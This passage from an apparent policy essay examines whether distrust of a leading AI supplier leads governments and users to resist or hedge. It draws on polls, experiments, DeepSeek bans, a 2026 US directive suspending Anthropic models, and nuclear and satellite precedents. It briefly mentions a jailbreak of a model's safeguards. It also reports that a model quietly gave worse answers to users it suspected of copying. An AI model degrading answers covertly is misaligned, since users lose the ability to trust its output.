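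This view differs from the others in predicting that resistance grows with the supplier's lead, or with the threat the lead seems to carry, however well the supplier behaves. Countries would spend more on alternatives when the leading developer pulls further ahead, even in a year when it has behaved well, and would do so most where its system reaches furthest into essential services. A government that turns to sovereign AI only after a suspension like the one in June 2026 is reacting to conduct, so its decision is weak evidence for this view. If Brooks and Wohlforth are right, attempts to match the leader should fade once the gap becomes too large to close, while inexpensive forms of hedging continue. Those who object on principle would keep objecting through years of excellent service, until they gain either a say or an affordable way to leave. In Waltz's version, the strictest, Britain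 would be working about as hard as Sweden on a substitute for American AI, despite Britain's early access to the models.

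## Does distrust keep people and governments from using a system?

Suppose a doctor and a health minister both distrust the supplier of a very good AI system. If the system's capability and their dependence on it are enough to make them use it, both will do so anyway. If the supplier has to win their acceptance, both will hold back, the minister probably more than the doctor because voters are watching. Pollsters have measured this kind of distrust in dozens of countries. There is much less evidence of how it affects what people do, and that evidence differs between private users and governments.

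### Whom people say they trust

In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. It interviewed 3,605 adults in the United States and 28,333 elsewhere. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the results as medians, meaning the figure for the middle country when all are ranked. Pew asked the question again between February and May 2026, interviewing 13,696 adults in 12 other countries, and published the results in *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026).

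| Regulator | Trust it, 25 countries (2025) | Distrust it, 25 countries (2025) | Trust it, 12 other countries (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 35% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 43% |

The two lists have no country in common, so China's higher figure in 2026 does not show that opinions changed. The newer list is mostly middle-income countries, where people tend to think better of China. China was the most trusted of the three in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and the Palestinian territories, while the United States was the most trusted only in the Philippines. In half of the 12 places surveyed, people trusted their own government more than any of the three.

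Both times, people's answers followed their general opinion of the country. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, against 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In Peru, the figures for China were 57% and 26%. Nye would expect this. But people who know little about AI law may just be reporting whether they like the country. Only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about AI, and both publics were among the most trusting of American regulation.

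The question is also about governments as regulators. Someone may think Washington regulates AI badly and still think ChatGPT gives good advice, or may even want it lightly regulated.

The British research firm Public First came closer to asking about the systems themselves. It polled more than 18,000 people in eight advanced economies, including Canada, Germany and Japan, and seven emerging ones, including India, Nigeria and Vietnam (Zhang and Johnson, *AI becomes a top global concern*). *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that people in 11 of the 15 countries saw China as the leader in AI. Only Americans, Japanese, Indians and Vietnamese put the United States first. The article appeared on 15 June, three days after the directive that led Anthropic to suspend two models, so most people had probably answered before the suspension.

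Public opinion is a poor guide to who leads in AI capability, where American developers are still some months ahead. It also depends heavily on how pollsters ask. Just over half of the Americans in Public First's poll named their own country as the leader. When Pew Research Center asked Americans which country was more advanced in AI, 36% said China, and only 16% of chatbot users and 9% of non-users said the United States. Many others were unsure.

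Public First also asked whose models people trusted. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that people trusted models from their own country most. Japan came next and the United States just behind it, while China drew both strong trust and strong distrust. No Japanese company makes one of the leading models, and few people outside Japan can have used a Japanese one, so respondents were presumably judging the country rather than its models. A poll for the Rockefeller Foundation, taken in 34 countries from 21 July to 5 August 2026, found a similar pattern on a question unrelated to AI. According to The Straits Times' *Poll shows rising trust in global institutions*, 58% of people were comfortable with Japan taking a leading role in the world, against 39% for the United States and 37% for China.

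Nye seems to be right that a country's image affects what people say about its AI. But if it also determined which models they use, Japanese models would have far more users than they do.

### A country's image and a product's

Opinion of the United States has fallen sharply in a few years, which allows a rough test of whether distrust keeps people from using a system. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew interviews with 42,151 people in 36 countries. The share of Canadians who viewed the United States favourably fell from 57% in 2023 to 33% in 2026, while favourable views of China rose from 14% to 44%. The share of Swedes who thought the American government respected its people's freedoms fell from 61% in 2021 to 27%.

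If dislike of a country spreads to its AI, trust in ChatGPT should have fallen too. The polling firm Morning Consult asks people in 28 countries whether they trust ChatGPT to do the right thing "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all". Net trust is the share who trust it minus the share who don't. Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, gives these figures for April 2026, with the change since April 2025:

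| Country | Net trust in ChatGPT | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|
| India | 72.5 | +9.9 |
| Brazil | 55.5 | +8.2 |
| South Korea | 47.1 | +4.9 |
| Germany | 21.8 | +4.5 |
| France | 19.9 | +4.7 |
| United States | 18.0 | −1.4 |
| United Kingdom | 11.2 | +4.6 |
| Sweden | 10.5 | +4.6 |
| Australia | 6.7 | −6.5 |
| Canada | 3.0 | −3.1 |

Trust in ChatGPT rose in all seven European countries for which Laughlin gives a change. It also rose in Brazil and India during the year in which Washington imposed the tariffs that Walt describes. Trust fell in Canada, which has the lowest score of the 28 countries, and this seems to support the attraction view. But trust also fell in the United States, where people are very unlikely to have turned against ChatGPT because it is American. Laughlin finds that distrust is concentrated in the rich English-speaking countries, where people have soured on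 AI in general. That would explain the Canadian figure without reference to Donald Trump.

A low level of trust may still hurt a supplier. Sweden's score is still very low, and a supplier might have scored better there if Swedes thought better of its country. One year is also a short period, and even eight years may have been too few for Rose to detect such changes in trade. The safest conclusion is that a country's image and a product's reputation can move in opposite directions for at least a year.

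### Using what one distrusts

In Public First's poll, 19% of people outside the United States said they did not trust an American model. Most people who distrusted American models were nevertheless using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. If that holds for the non-Americans among them, fewer than 9.5% of people outside the United States both distrusted American models and used none of these three. Distrust must have kept away fewer still, since some of those people would not have used a chatbot anyway.

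The same thing happened inside the United States. The share of Americans who said they used AI chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. The share who did not trust AI at all also rose, from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026, when Morning Consult surveyed 1,048 adults. These figures show that use can grow while trust falls, but they are weak evidence about foreign suppliers because they measure distrust of AI in general.

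In Japan, by contrast, ChatGPT and Gemini each gained more than 15 percentage points in their share of users in the year to April 2026, and trust in both rose at the same time. Trust may have brought in the users, as the attraction view suggests, but it is at least as likely that people tried a useful assistant, came to no serious harm and then began to trust it. Monthly national averages cannot distinguish between these explanations. Following the same people over time could, by showing whether they trusted the product before they started using it.

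Americans downloaded the Chinese company DeepSeek's app in large numbers in January 2025, although American officials had been warning about Chinese technology for years. In March and April 2026, 16% of Americans trusted DeepSeek, 16% distrusted it and 68% had no opinion. Because most Americans have no view of the best-known Chinese AI company, they are unlikely to punish anybody for using it. Goldsmith and Horiuchi's condition for foreign opinion to matter is that the public is actively debating the question, and that condition is not met here.

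But a download is free and doesn't commit anyone to anything. Companies have more to lose, yet they have also mostly put performance first. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, published after Anthropic's suspension, quotes Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's national research centre, as saying that most European businesses rank adoption and productivity above full sovereignty. In May 2026 the French defence company Thales signed a partnership with Google Cloud to provide a "sovereign cloud" in Germany.

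Distrust does seem to lead companies to prepare for losing access to AI systems. Red Hat, which sells open-source software, surveyed 500 people who make technology decisions for companies in five European countries. ITPro's *UK firms accelerate ‘sovereign AI’ plans* reports that 67% of the British firms had an exit strategy in case their main AI provider restricted access, while 87% were using AI agents. Of the firms with a strategy, 43% still expected moderate to significant damage from a restriction. Red Hat profits when companies worry about this, and a plan takes little effort to write, but these firms are still taking some precaution.

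### Experiments on national origin

Polls cannot separate a supplier's nationality from everything else about it, because people who distrust DeepSeek may dislike China, the quality of the app or its privacy policy. An experimenter can isolate the effect of nationality by keeping the product the same and changing only the country it is said to come from.

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, ran an experiment with 403 American adults in April 2026. Each participant gave an opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, about either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. They then read about a new AI model, described to some as the American "DiscoveryAI" and to others as the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Both names were invented, and everyone actually talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue against the participant's opinion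 for three rounds.

The model persuaded participants, moving their average position from 25.4 to 35.8 on a scale where higher numbers are closer to the model's side. Labeling the model "American" or "Chinese" made no detectable difference to that shift. Liu and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to disregard, and ruled out a label effect larger than 0.28 standard deviations. Participants rarely attacked the model or its origin, doing so in 4 of 543 messages to the "American" model and 6 of 666 to the "Chinese" one.

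The label did affect what people thought beforehand. Participants rated the two models as equally competent but gave the Chinese one lower marks for what the researchers call human-like trust, meaning belief in its good intentions and integrity. The gap was 0.26 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call small. Despite doubting the maker's motives, people listened to the arguments about as openly as the other participants did.

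The experiment did not test whether people would choose to use a Chinese model, which is the decision that matters most here. Liu and colleagues paid people to talk to a randomly assigned model, so nobody could refuse the Chinese one. They also excluded 40 people who failed to recall the model's name or country. This should have made an effect easier to find, since everyone left had noticed the label. But judging by the message counts, 181 people remained in the American group and 222 in the Chinese group, and if the exclusions fell mostly on one side, the groups may no longer be comparable. University graduates were also over-represented, and debating social media for three rounds is very different from trusting a system with a cancer diagnosis.

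Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China between February and April 2025, all of whom had recently used both a Chinese assistant and a foreign one. On a five-point scale, they gave DeepSeek 3.44 and ChatGPT 3.18 (a gap of 0.38 standard deviations) for affective trust, which covers emotional reliance and the sense that the assistant understands and supports the user. The gap was smaller for cognitive trust, or belief in competence and reliability, with scores of 3.58 and 3.51 (0.13 standard deviations).

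DeepSeek's advantage came mostly from people who trusted the Chinese government's handling of AI. On affective trust, they scored DeepSeek 3.68 and ChatGPT 3.25, while people with low trust in the government's handling of AI scored them 3.20 and 3.11. The low-trust group rated the two about equally on competence. People apparently transferred their opinion of the government to the product, which fits the Pew results.

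The survey compared two real products, so nationality is not the only possible cause of its results. DeepSeek may write better Chinese, and it was at the height of its fame during the survey. Many respondents were students. Huang and colleagues only admitted people who had used both kinds of assistant, so they could not measure how many people distrust kept away. They did find that some people use a foreign assistant they trust less, even when they have to get around their own country's restrictions to reach it.

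The Americans in Liu's study and the Chinese respondents in Huang's both judged the foreign system nearly or fully as competent as the domestic one, but had more doubts about its intentions. Better benchmark scores would do little to reduce that kind of distrust. The distrust had little effect on whether people used the system or listened to it.

The results change when people answer as citizens. In a pilot experiment from *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, presented at a political economy conference in 2025, Zhang and Zu described either AI or electric cars to 199 Americans and asked whether the government should restrict or encourage the technology's use. They varied how advanced the technology was and who owned it. Foreign ownership lowered support by 0.58 points, which is about half a standard deviation and larger than either trust gap above.

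| Owner | Support if the technology is average | Support if it is among the most advanced |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent's own country | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A friendly country | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| A competitor | 2.9 | 2.6 |

On the power view, support should rise from left to right, because a better system is harder to do without. Support didn't rise for any owner, and it fell for foreign owners. That is closer to Walt's idea that countries find capability threatening when others have it. But this is weak evidence, because the 199 people were spread over many versions and each average comes from a few dozen answers at most. Zhang and Zu's statistical model also gives friendly ownership a negative effect, although their averages are higher for friends than for competitors, and the poster does not explain the contradiction. They plan to repeat the experiment with 2,200 people each in the United States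 and China, which would be enough to find out whether the pattern is real.

### Where governments refuse

A question about what the government should encourage is nearer to a ministry's decision than a question about one's own phone. It is also where distrust has had its clearest effects. In the months after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, several governments restricted it:

- Italy's data protection authority ordered the company on 30 January to stop processing Italians' data, after the company had replied that European law did not apply to it.
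- Taiwan's digital ministry told government agencies not to use the service.
- Australia ordered its departments on 4 February to remove it from official devices, but left citizens free to use it on their own.
- In South Korea several ministries blocked it on work computers. At the privacy regulator's request, DeepSeek also stopped new downloads until late April, when it had revised its privacy policy.
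- The Czech government barred public administration from using it that July.

Most of these orders applied only to officials. The Italian and South Korean regulators did restrict private users' access, but they relied on privacy law, which would also apply to an American company that violated it. The objection to servers in China also doesn't apply to a copy of DeepSeek's model that runs on a ministry's own computers.

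The bans may be only weak evidence against the power view. R1 was nearly as good as OpenAI's o1 and far cheaper, but the governments may have lost very little by banning it. If an American assistant is worth 100 a year to an Australian department and DeepSeek's is worth 98, the department loses only 2 by banning DeepSeek, which even mild suspicion would outweigh. A defender of the power view could say that governments act on distrust when they lose little by it, and that the real test would be a ban on the only good system.

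France's health data platform is a closer test, because for years the authorities thought only Microsoft was good enough to host it. Microsoft kept the contract during that time, but the regulator's distrust prevented it from hosting the full copy of the national insurance data, the most sensitive part of the work.

More than three-quarters of the people in Public First's poll thought it important to keep their data in their own country. People who distrust American models may still use them because asking ChatGPT for a recipe, for example, gives away little, and they can stop at any time. A patient whose hospital sends records abroad has no such choice, and the minister who signed the contract is responsible for millions of patients. Because the stakes are higher and the individual has less control, the same distrust should matter far more in a hospital than on a phone. Officials who cannot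 do without a foreign system can still require that it run on local servers, keep patients' records out of it or write an exit plan. The Thales partnership with Google is an arrangement of this kind.

On present evidence, distrust barely affects private use, leads companies to prepare alternatives, and can stop a government from using a system when the use is sensitive and a substitute exists. The evidence is strongest for private use. For governments, it comes from a handful of cases in which the effects of privacy law, security policy and distrust of a country are hard to separate.

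### Evidence that would settle it

The most useful experiment would let people refuse. A researcher could offer the same model under an American, a Chinese or a Japanese label, beside a weaker domestic one, and record which they open and whether they return a month later. It would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in uptake from 50% to 45%, at the usual 5% significance level, each label needs about

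(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560 people.

A study comparing two labels would need about 3,100 participants, nearly eight times as many as Liu and colleagues had. Varying the quality of the domestic model would show how large a capability lead has to be before people stop caring which country a model comes from. Asking some participants to use the model for a recipe and others to use it for their own medical history would test whether the sensitivity of the task matters as much as it seems to.

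Procurement records are the natural source of evidence on governments. A researcher would need the losing bids as well as the winning ones, with prices and technical scores, to compare offers of similar quality from suppliers of different nationalities. If Swedish public bodies now turn down American models that score as well as their rivals at the same price, and did not do so in 2022, American suppliers are losing contracts because of distrust. The records would also show whether a ministry that signed a contract had first removed the sensitive data from it, which a count of customers would miss.

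## What happens when the leader withholds or withdraws access

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns suppliers that were still willing to serve the people who distrusted them. But in April 2026 Anthropic limited a new model to organisations it chose, and in June the United States ordered the company to bar all foreigners from its two newest models. The order lasted less than three weeks, but it was the kind of cut-off that European officials had long worried about.

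### A model for chosen partners

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that it found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The company gave the model to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted defenders to be able to repair their systems before attackers got a similar tool.

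All eleven launch partners were American. A repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it, but European banks also run their own software, which no outsider will check. According to The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*, Germany's central bank called on the European Union in late April to demand access, because European banks could not otherwise test their systems against an attacker with a comparable model. Euro-area finance ministers discussed the problem on 4 May, when none of their governments had access to the model. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, by contrast, warned that giving banks broad access at once could overwhelm the teams that would have to deal with whatever the model found.

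For weeks, the White House had blocked Anthropic from admitting about 70 more organisations because officials worried about misuse and thought the secure facilities and monitoring needed for a larger group did not exist yet. The US National Security Agency was already using the model. On 2 June, after further talks with the government, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, provided they met the company's security requirements. The day before, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported that one place would go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

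Events so far had fit the power view. The European authorities that were left out, apart from FINMA, asked for access, and nobody proposed boycotting the supplier. But they wanted Mythos mostly because attackers might soon have something like it, which is a stronger and less friendly motive than wanting a better product.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later, the US government sent the company an export-control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the order as covering every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable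 way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models remained available.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called this the first known use of American export controls against a particular leading AI model. Companies whose software automatically switches to the newest model were especially exposed. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, found export controls an awkward fit because they govern goods, software and technical information that cross a border. The model stays in the United States, and foreign customers only send it questions and receive answers. It is unclear whether that is an export.

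The government acted on a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's launch partners. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and officials feared it would give ordinary users the hacking abilities Anthropic had reserved for Mythos.

Anthropic disputed both the facts and the procedure. On the facts, it replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) later reported that every model Anthropic tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could also reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with access to the same models could repeat the test. If the result is right, the directive denied foreigners very little that they could not have got from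 China.

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It objected that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It also thought that applying the government's standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the lack of detail and written evidence was a failure of transparency.

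### What it took to get the models back

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. His letter named the organisations and covered their foreign employees, so access depended more on employment than on nationality. On 30 June he lifted the controls, and the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown, Fable 5 was back for users worldwide. Mythos 5 at first returned only to a set of American organisations.

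Anthropic had made concessions in the meantime. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that the company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised designated American agencies earlier access to its models and safeguards. It trained a new filter that stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Programmers abroad thus regained access on terms that Anthropic and the US government had settled between themselves.

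Like Anthropic, OpenAI faced such demands. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI objected to making this arrangement permanent.

Foreign organisations had to wait longest for Mythos, and each new version started the wait again.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Who could use it |
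|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Eleven launch partners and over 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, in over 15 countries, after security checks |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | A small number of existing partners |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | A set of US organisations |
| 10 September | Mythos 5 | ENISA as well |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | Nobody outside the United States |
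| November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted cybersecurity and biology organisations |

ENISA received access to Mythos more than three months after Anthropic first offered it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) attributes the delay to arguments over what the agency could do with the model, which the American restrictions then complicated. By the time ENISA began testing Mythos 5, there was a newer version it could not access. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in the same month that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

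Britain is the hardest case for the view that shared control makes dominance acceptable. Its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before release, but Britain had no part in the decision that cut off its users, along with everyone else, on 12 June. Washington later asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports the White House's reason as "because they're American companies". British ministers had to lobby for the reversal in October. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Pettit would say that Britain is no freer than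 before, because Washington can withdraw this favour as easily as it granted it.

### The G7's "trusted partners"

The ban came three days before the G7 leaders met at Évian. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* reported, citing diplomatic sources, that delegates at the opening dinner raised with Lutnick the idea of exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies. Macron also raised the matter directly with Anthropic's chief executive.

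Most European leaders objected to being denied access, not to restrictions as such. Macron thought it good that American officials had recognised the danger of leading models, but he called their reaction "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). The European Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that rules against serious risks are justified, but not rules that discriminate against trusted partners (Bertuzzi, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, praised American efforts to make developers act responsibly. According to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026), Washington had failed to distinguish its allies from its adversaries.

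Others concluded that American models were risky to build on. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly said so to the other leaders. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* adds that Anthropic had itself damaged trust the day before the ban, when it apologised after people discovered that Fable had been quietly giving worse answers to users it suspected of copying its technology. This may be more worrying than a cutoff, because customers can see when a service has stopped but may go on relying on answers that have become worse without notice.

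The formula did not produce a scheme. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the leaders used their joint statement to ask finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how leading models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Chatham House's *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) notes that France planned the agenda to avoid subjects the United States would not discuss, and that the summit did not address many countries' wish to control how American and Chinese digital products operate on their territory. The leaders did agree to share data and develop common methods for assessing AI models, according to Bitter's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026).

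Nine days later Lutnick's letter used "trusted partners" again, this time to mean the organisations on Washington's list. Macron had wanted a status that allied governments could hold and rely on. Instead, ENISA and the British institute got access by negotiating for each version separately. By October President Trump had rejected technology executives' calls for a coordinated international approach.

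### Plans and money

Governments often announce plans after a shock, so the money they commit is a better guide to how seriously they took the ban. At Évian, Macron promised to increase funding for French AI as insurance in case cooperation failed, but he named no sum. Earlier in June, before the directive, the European Commission had presented its "tech sovereignty" package, with measures to favour European cloud, chip and AI companies.

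Bitter cites several programmes, including the EU's InvestAI and France's PROQCIMA, as evidence that G7 members are pursuing independence with hundreds of billions of dollars. These programmes involve real money, but the directive did not cause them. The Commission launched InvestAI in February 2025, and PROQCIMA, a military programme for quantum computers, began in 2024. They are better evidence that European governments were already preparing for the risks of dependence.

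The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that France's domestic intelligence service announced in June that it would replace Palantir with the French company ChapsVision, and that its German counterpart had also dropped Palantir. Intelligence services take longer than two weeks to choose a new data system, so these decisions must also have begun before the ban. Palantir is also not the company that Washington had ordered to cut people off. Still, these decisions are the strongest kind of evidence, because an agency that changes supplier has to pay for the move and rely on the new system.

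The German Marshall Fund expects Europe to gradually put national security data on its own systems while businesses keep using American technology, which would be a form of hedging. Bertuzzi found that European governments were far from agreeing on how much they would spend to go further.

### Whether customers left

If the ban had badly damaged foreign demand, Anthropic's sales should have shown it. They grew instead. According to the company's securities filing of November 2026, revenue in the third quarter was about 47% higher than in the second. It is tempting to conclude that customers did not care, but this number is a poor measure of what foreigners did, for several reasons:

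- It combines American and foreign customers. Sales abroad could have stagnated while sales at home made up for them.
- The quarter began on 1 July, the day Fable came back. It therefore includes almost none of the period when the models were unavailable.
- Growth had been about 144% in the previous quarter, so it slowed sharply. A critic could blame the ban for that, but no company keeps growing at such a rate.
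- Large customers sign contracts for a year or more. One that decided in June to leave might still be paying in September.
- The whole market was growing quickly, and a supplier can lose share in such a market while its revenue rises.

A researcher could measure the effect by comparing Anthropic's monthly foreign revenue with that of a supplier the ban did not affect, such as Mistral. OpenAI would be a weaker comparison because the same government could also cut off OpenAI's customers.

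Evidence of what individual customers did is limited. Sheba Medical Center in Israel signed its agreement with OpenAI in July, a few weeks after Washington had shown that it could shut foreigners out of an American model. The British companies in Red Hat's survey wrote exit strategies while continuing to use AI agents. Neither example involves Anthropic's customers, but both fit the pattern of people preparing for a cut-off and carrying on.

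The June episode was also a mild test. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so no hospital had rebuilt its services around it, and customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models. If Washington had shut down every American model for six months, the result would probably have been very different.

The health ministry's calculation shows why such a ban might frighten customers without driving them away. With a foreign system worth 100 a year, an alternative worth 60 and a cut-off that costs 200, the cut-off threshold was a yearly risk of 20%. Suppose the ministry had thought before June that it was dealing with one of two kinds of American government: a restrained one, with a 2% yearly chance of cutting off allies, or an erratic one, with a 30% chance. If it gave the erratic kind one chance in five, its overall estimate was

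0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%,

which is well below the threshold. A cut-off is much more likely under the erratic kind, so once one has happened the probability that the government is erratic rises to

(0.2 × 0.30) / (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 79%,

and the estimated yearly risk rises to 0.79 × 30% + 0.21 × 2%, or about 24%. On these invented numbers, a single directive is enough to make the ministry leave.

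But the ministry has also learned what a cut-off may look like. If it now expects one to last a few weeks, with older models still running, the loss might be 60 instead of 200. The threshold then rises to (100 − 60) / 60, or about 67%, and the ministry should stay. With these numbers, its expected yearly loss is about 14 (24% of 60), close to the 15 (7.6% of 200) before the ban, because cut-offs now seem more likely but less severe.

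Officials can therefore agree on what happened in June and still disagree about whether to leave. An official who thinks the next cut-off will resemble June's should stay. One who expects it to come in a trade dispute, cover every American model and last until the ministry's government gives in should use the figure of 200 and start looking for a replacement.

### Controls on both sides

Later measures also made the wider supply of AI less certain. A US rule of November 2026 covers remote access to advanced chips, which means using chips in someone else's data centre over the internet. Governments that want their own model but cannot buy enough chips often rent them this way, so a sovereign model may still depend on a US government decision.

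On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology that developers have already released as open source, and simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The American directive was almost the reverse, since it cut off online access but did not affect models that people had already downloaded.

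A ministry that keeps a Chinese open-weight model in reserve could go on using its copy. The next version might need a licence, though an easier one to get. Open-weight models lose value as the leading systems improve, so the reserve stays useful only if the ministry can keep getting updates.

### Enriched uranium and the Symphonie satellites

Two earlier cases suggest how long a substitute takes to appear after access is denied. Most nuclear power reactors need enriched uranium, in which the proportion of the isotope uranium-235 has been raised. In the early 1970s the United States did nearly all the enrichment for non-communist countries. In the summer of 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped accepting new orders because its plants were fully committed, and it made some existing foreign orders conditional. Brazil, one of the affected customers, signed an agreement with West Germany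 the following year for reactors and an enrichment technology, which never reached commercial use. In 1978 Congress attached stricter conditions to nuclear exports, including those under existing agreements.

Europe developed substitutes for American enriched uranium. France and several partners had founded Eurodif in 1973, and its plant in southern France began production in 1979 and reached full capacity in 1982, five and eight years after the United States stopped taking new orders. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had signed the treaty that led to Urenco in 1970, and its first commercial plants opened later that decade.

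The dates weaken the claim that the denial caused the substitutes, because both projects began while American supply was still available. Waltz would say that the Europeans were preparing for a dominant supplier to let them down. But they also had nuclear industries to support and a growing market to sell to, and Brooks and Wohlforth would want those motives ruled out before accepting that explanation. The American decision probably helped the projects by bringing Eurodif customers and making the expense easier to defend.

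The Symphonie case is closer to a deliberate restriction. France and West Germany built two communications satellites in the early 1970s and planned to launch them on a European rocket, Europa. After Europa failed, they turned to the United States, which agreed to launch the satellites on condition that they remain experimental and not compete commercially with the US-dominated INTELSAT. American rockets launched them in December 1974 and August 1975.

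European governments had meanwhile agreed in July 1973 to build a new rocket, Ariane. It first flew in December 1979 and made its first commercial flight in May 1984, carrying a satellite for an American company. Here too the French had wanted their own rocket for years. Other governments had doubted it was worth the cost while the Americans were willing to launch European satellites, but the conditions on Symphonie weakened that objection.

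The substitutes took roughly five to eleven years, depending on whether the count ends at first production or regular commercial service. AI competitors catch up faster. The Council on Foreign Relations article puts China's leading models three to eight months behind the American ones, and Anthropic expected in June that other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months.

Once Eurodif could enrich uranium to the required level, however, its product was the same as the American one, and no American advance could make it obsolete. In the ministry's terms, an alternative worth 98 against the leader's 100 lowers the threshold to (100 − 98) / 200, or 1%, so even a small risk of being cut off justifies switching. A model that matches Mythos a year late, by contrast, has to compete with whatever Anthropic is selling by then. As long as the leader keeps improving, the alternative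 may stay at 60 and the threshold at 20%, however quickly others copy last year's system.

This difference favours the power view, which also did best in the months after the ban. The European authorities kept asking for Mythos, other foreign customers kept signing contracts with American developers, and there is no sign of the lost business that the attraction view predicts. The view that the leader must share control better predicted what governments would complain about, which was their exclusion from the decision. It did less well at predicting the behaviour of Britain, which kept cooperating even though its part in testing had not protected it. InvestAI, like Urenco, started early, which gives some support to the view that dominance provokes resistance before the leader misbehaves.

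Six months is too short to settle the matter. Electricity companies kept taking American enriched uranium under existing contracts the whole time France was building Eurodif's plant. American deliveries in 1976 showed no sign that the near-monopoly was ending.

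## Can a leader make promises that others will believe?

After the June directive, a foreign health ministry would be much more willing to depend on an American model if it believed that the US government would not, or could not, order another cut-off. Creating that belief takes a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because whoever made it would lose a lot by breaking it or could not break it.

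In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An adversary that expected trampling might attack first, so the United States would have selfish reasons to reassure it. A ministry choosing software has much less to fear than a nuclear power, but both need a promise that will still hold when the leader is stronger and someone else is in charge of it.

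### Signals that cost something

Officials who plan to break a promise can publicly state good intentions as easily as officials who plan to keep it. A costly signal is an action whose cost either reveals what the leader wants or changes what it would later gain by misbehaving. Patell and Guest borrow a classification from the political scientist Kai Quek, who sorts these costs by when the leader incurs them and whether they depend on its later conduct.

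| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | What keeping the promise does to the cost | Example for an AI supplier |
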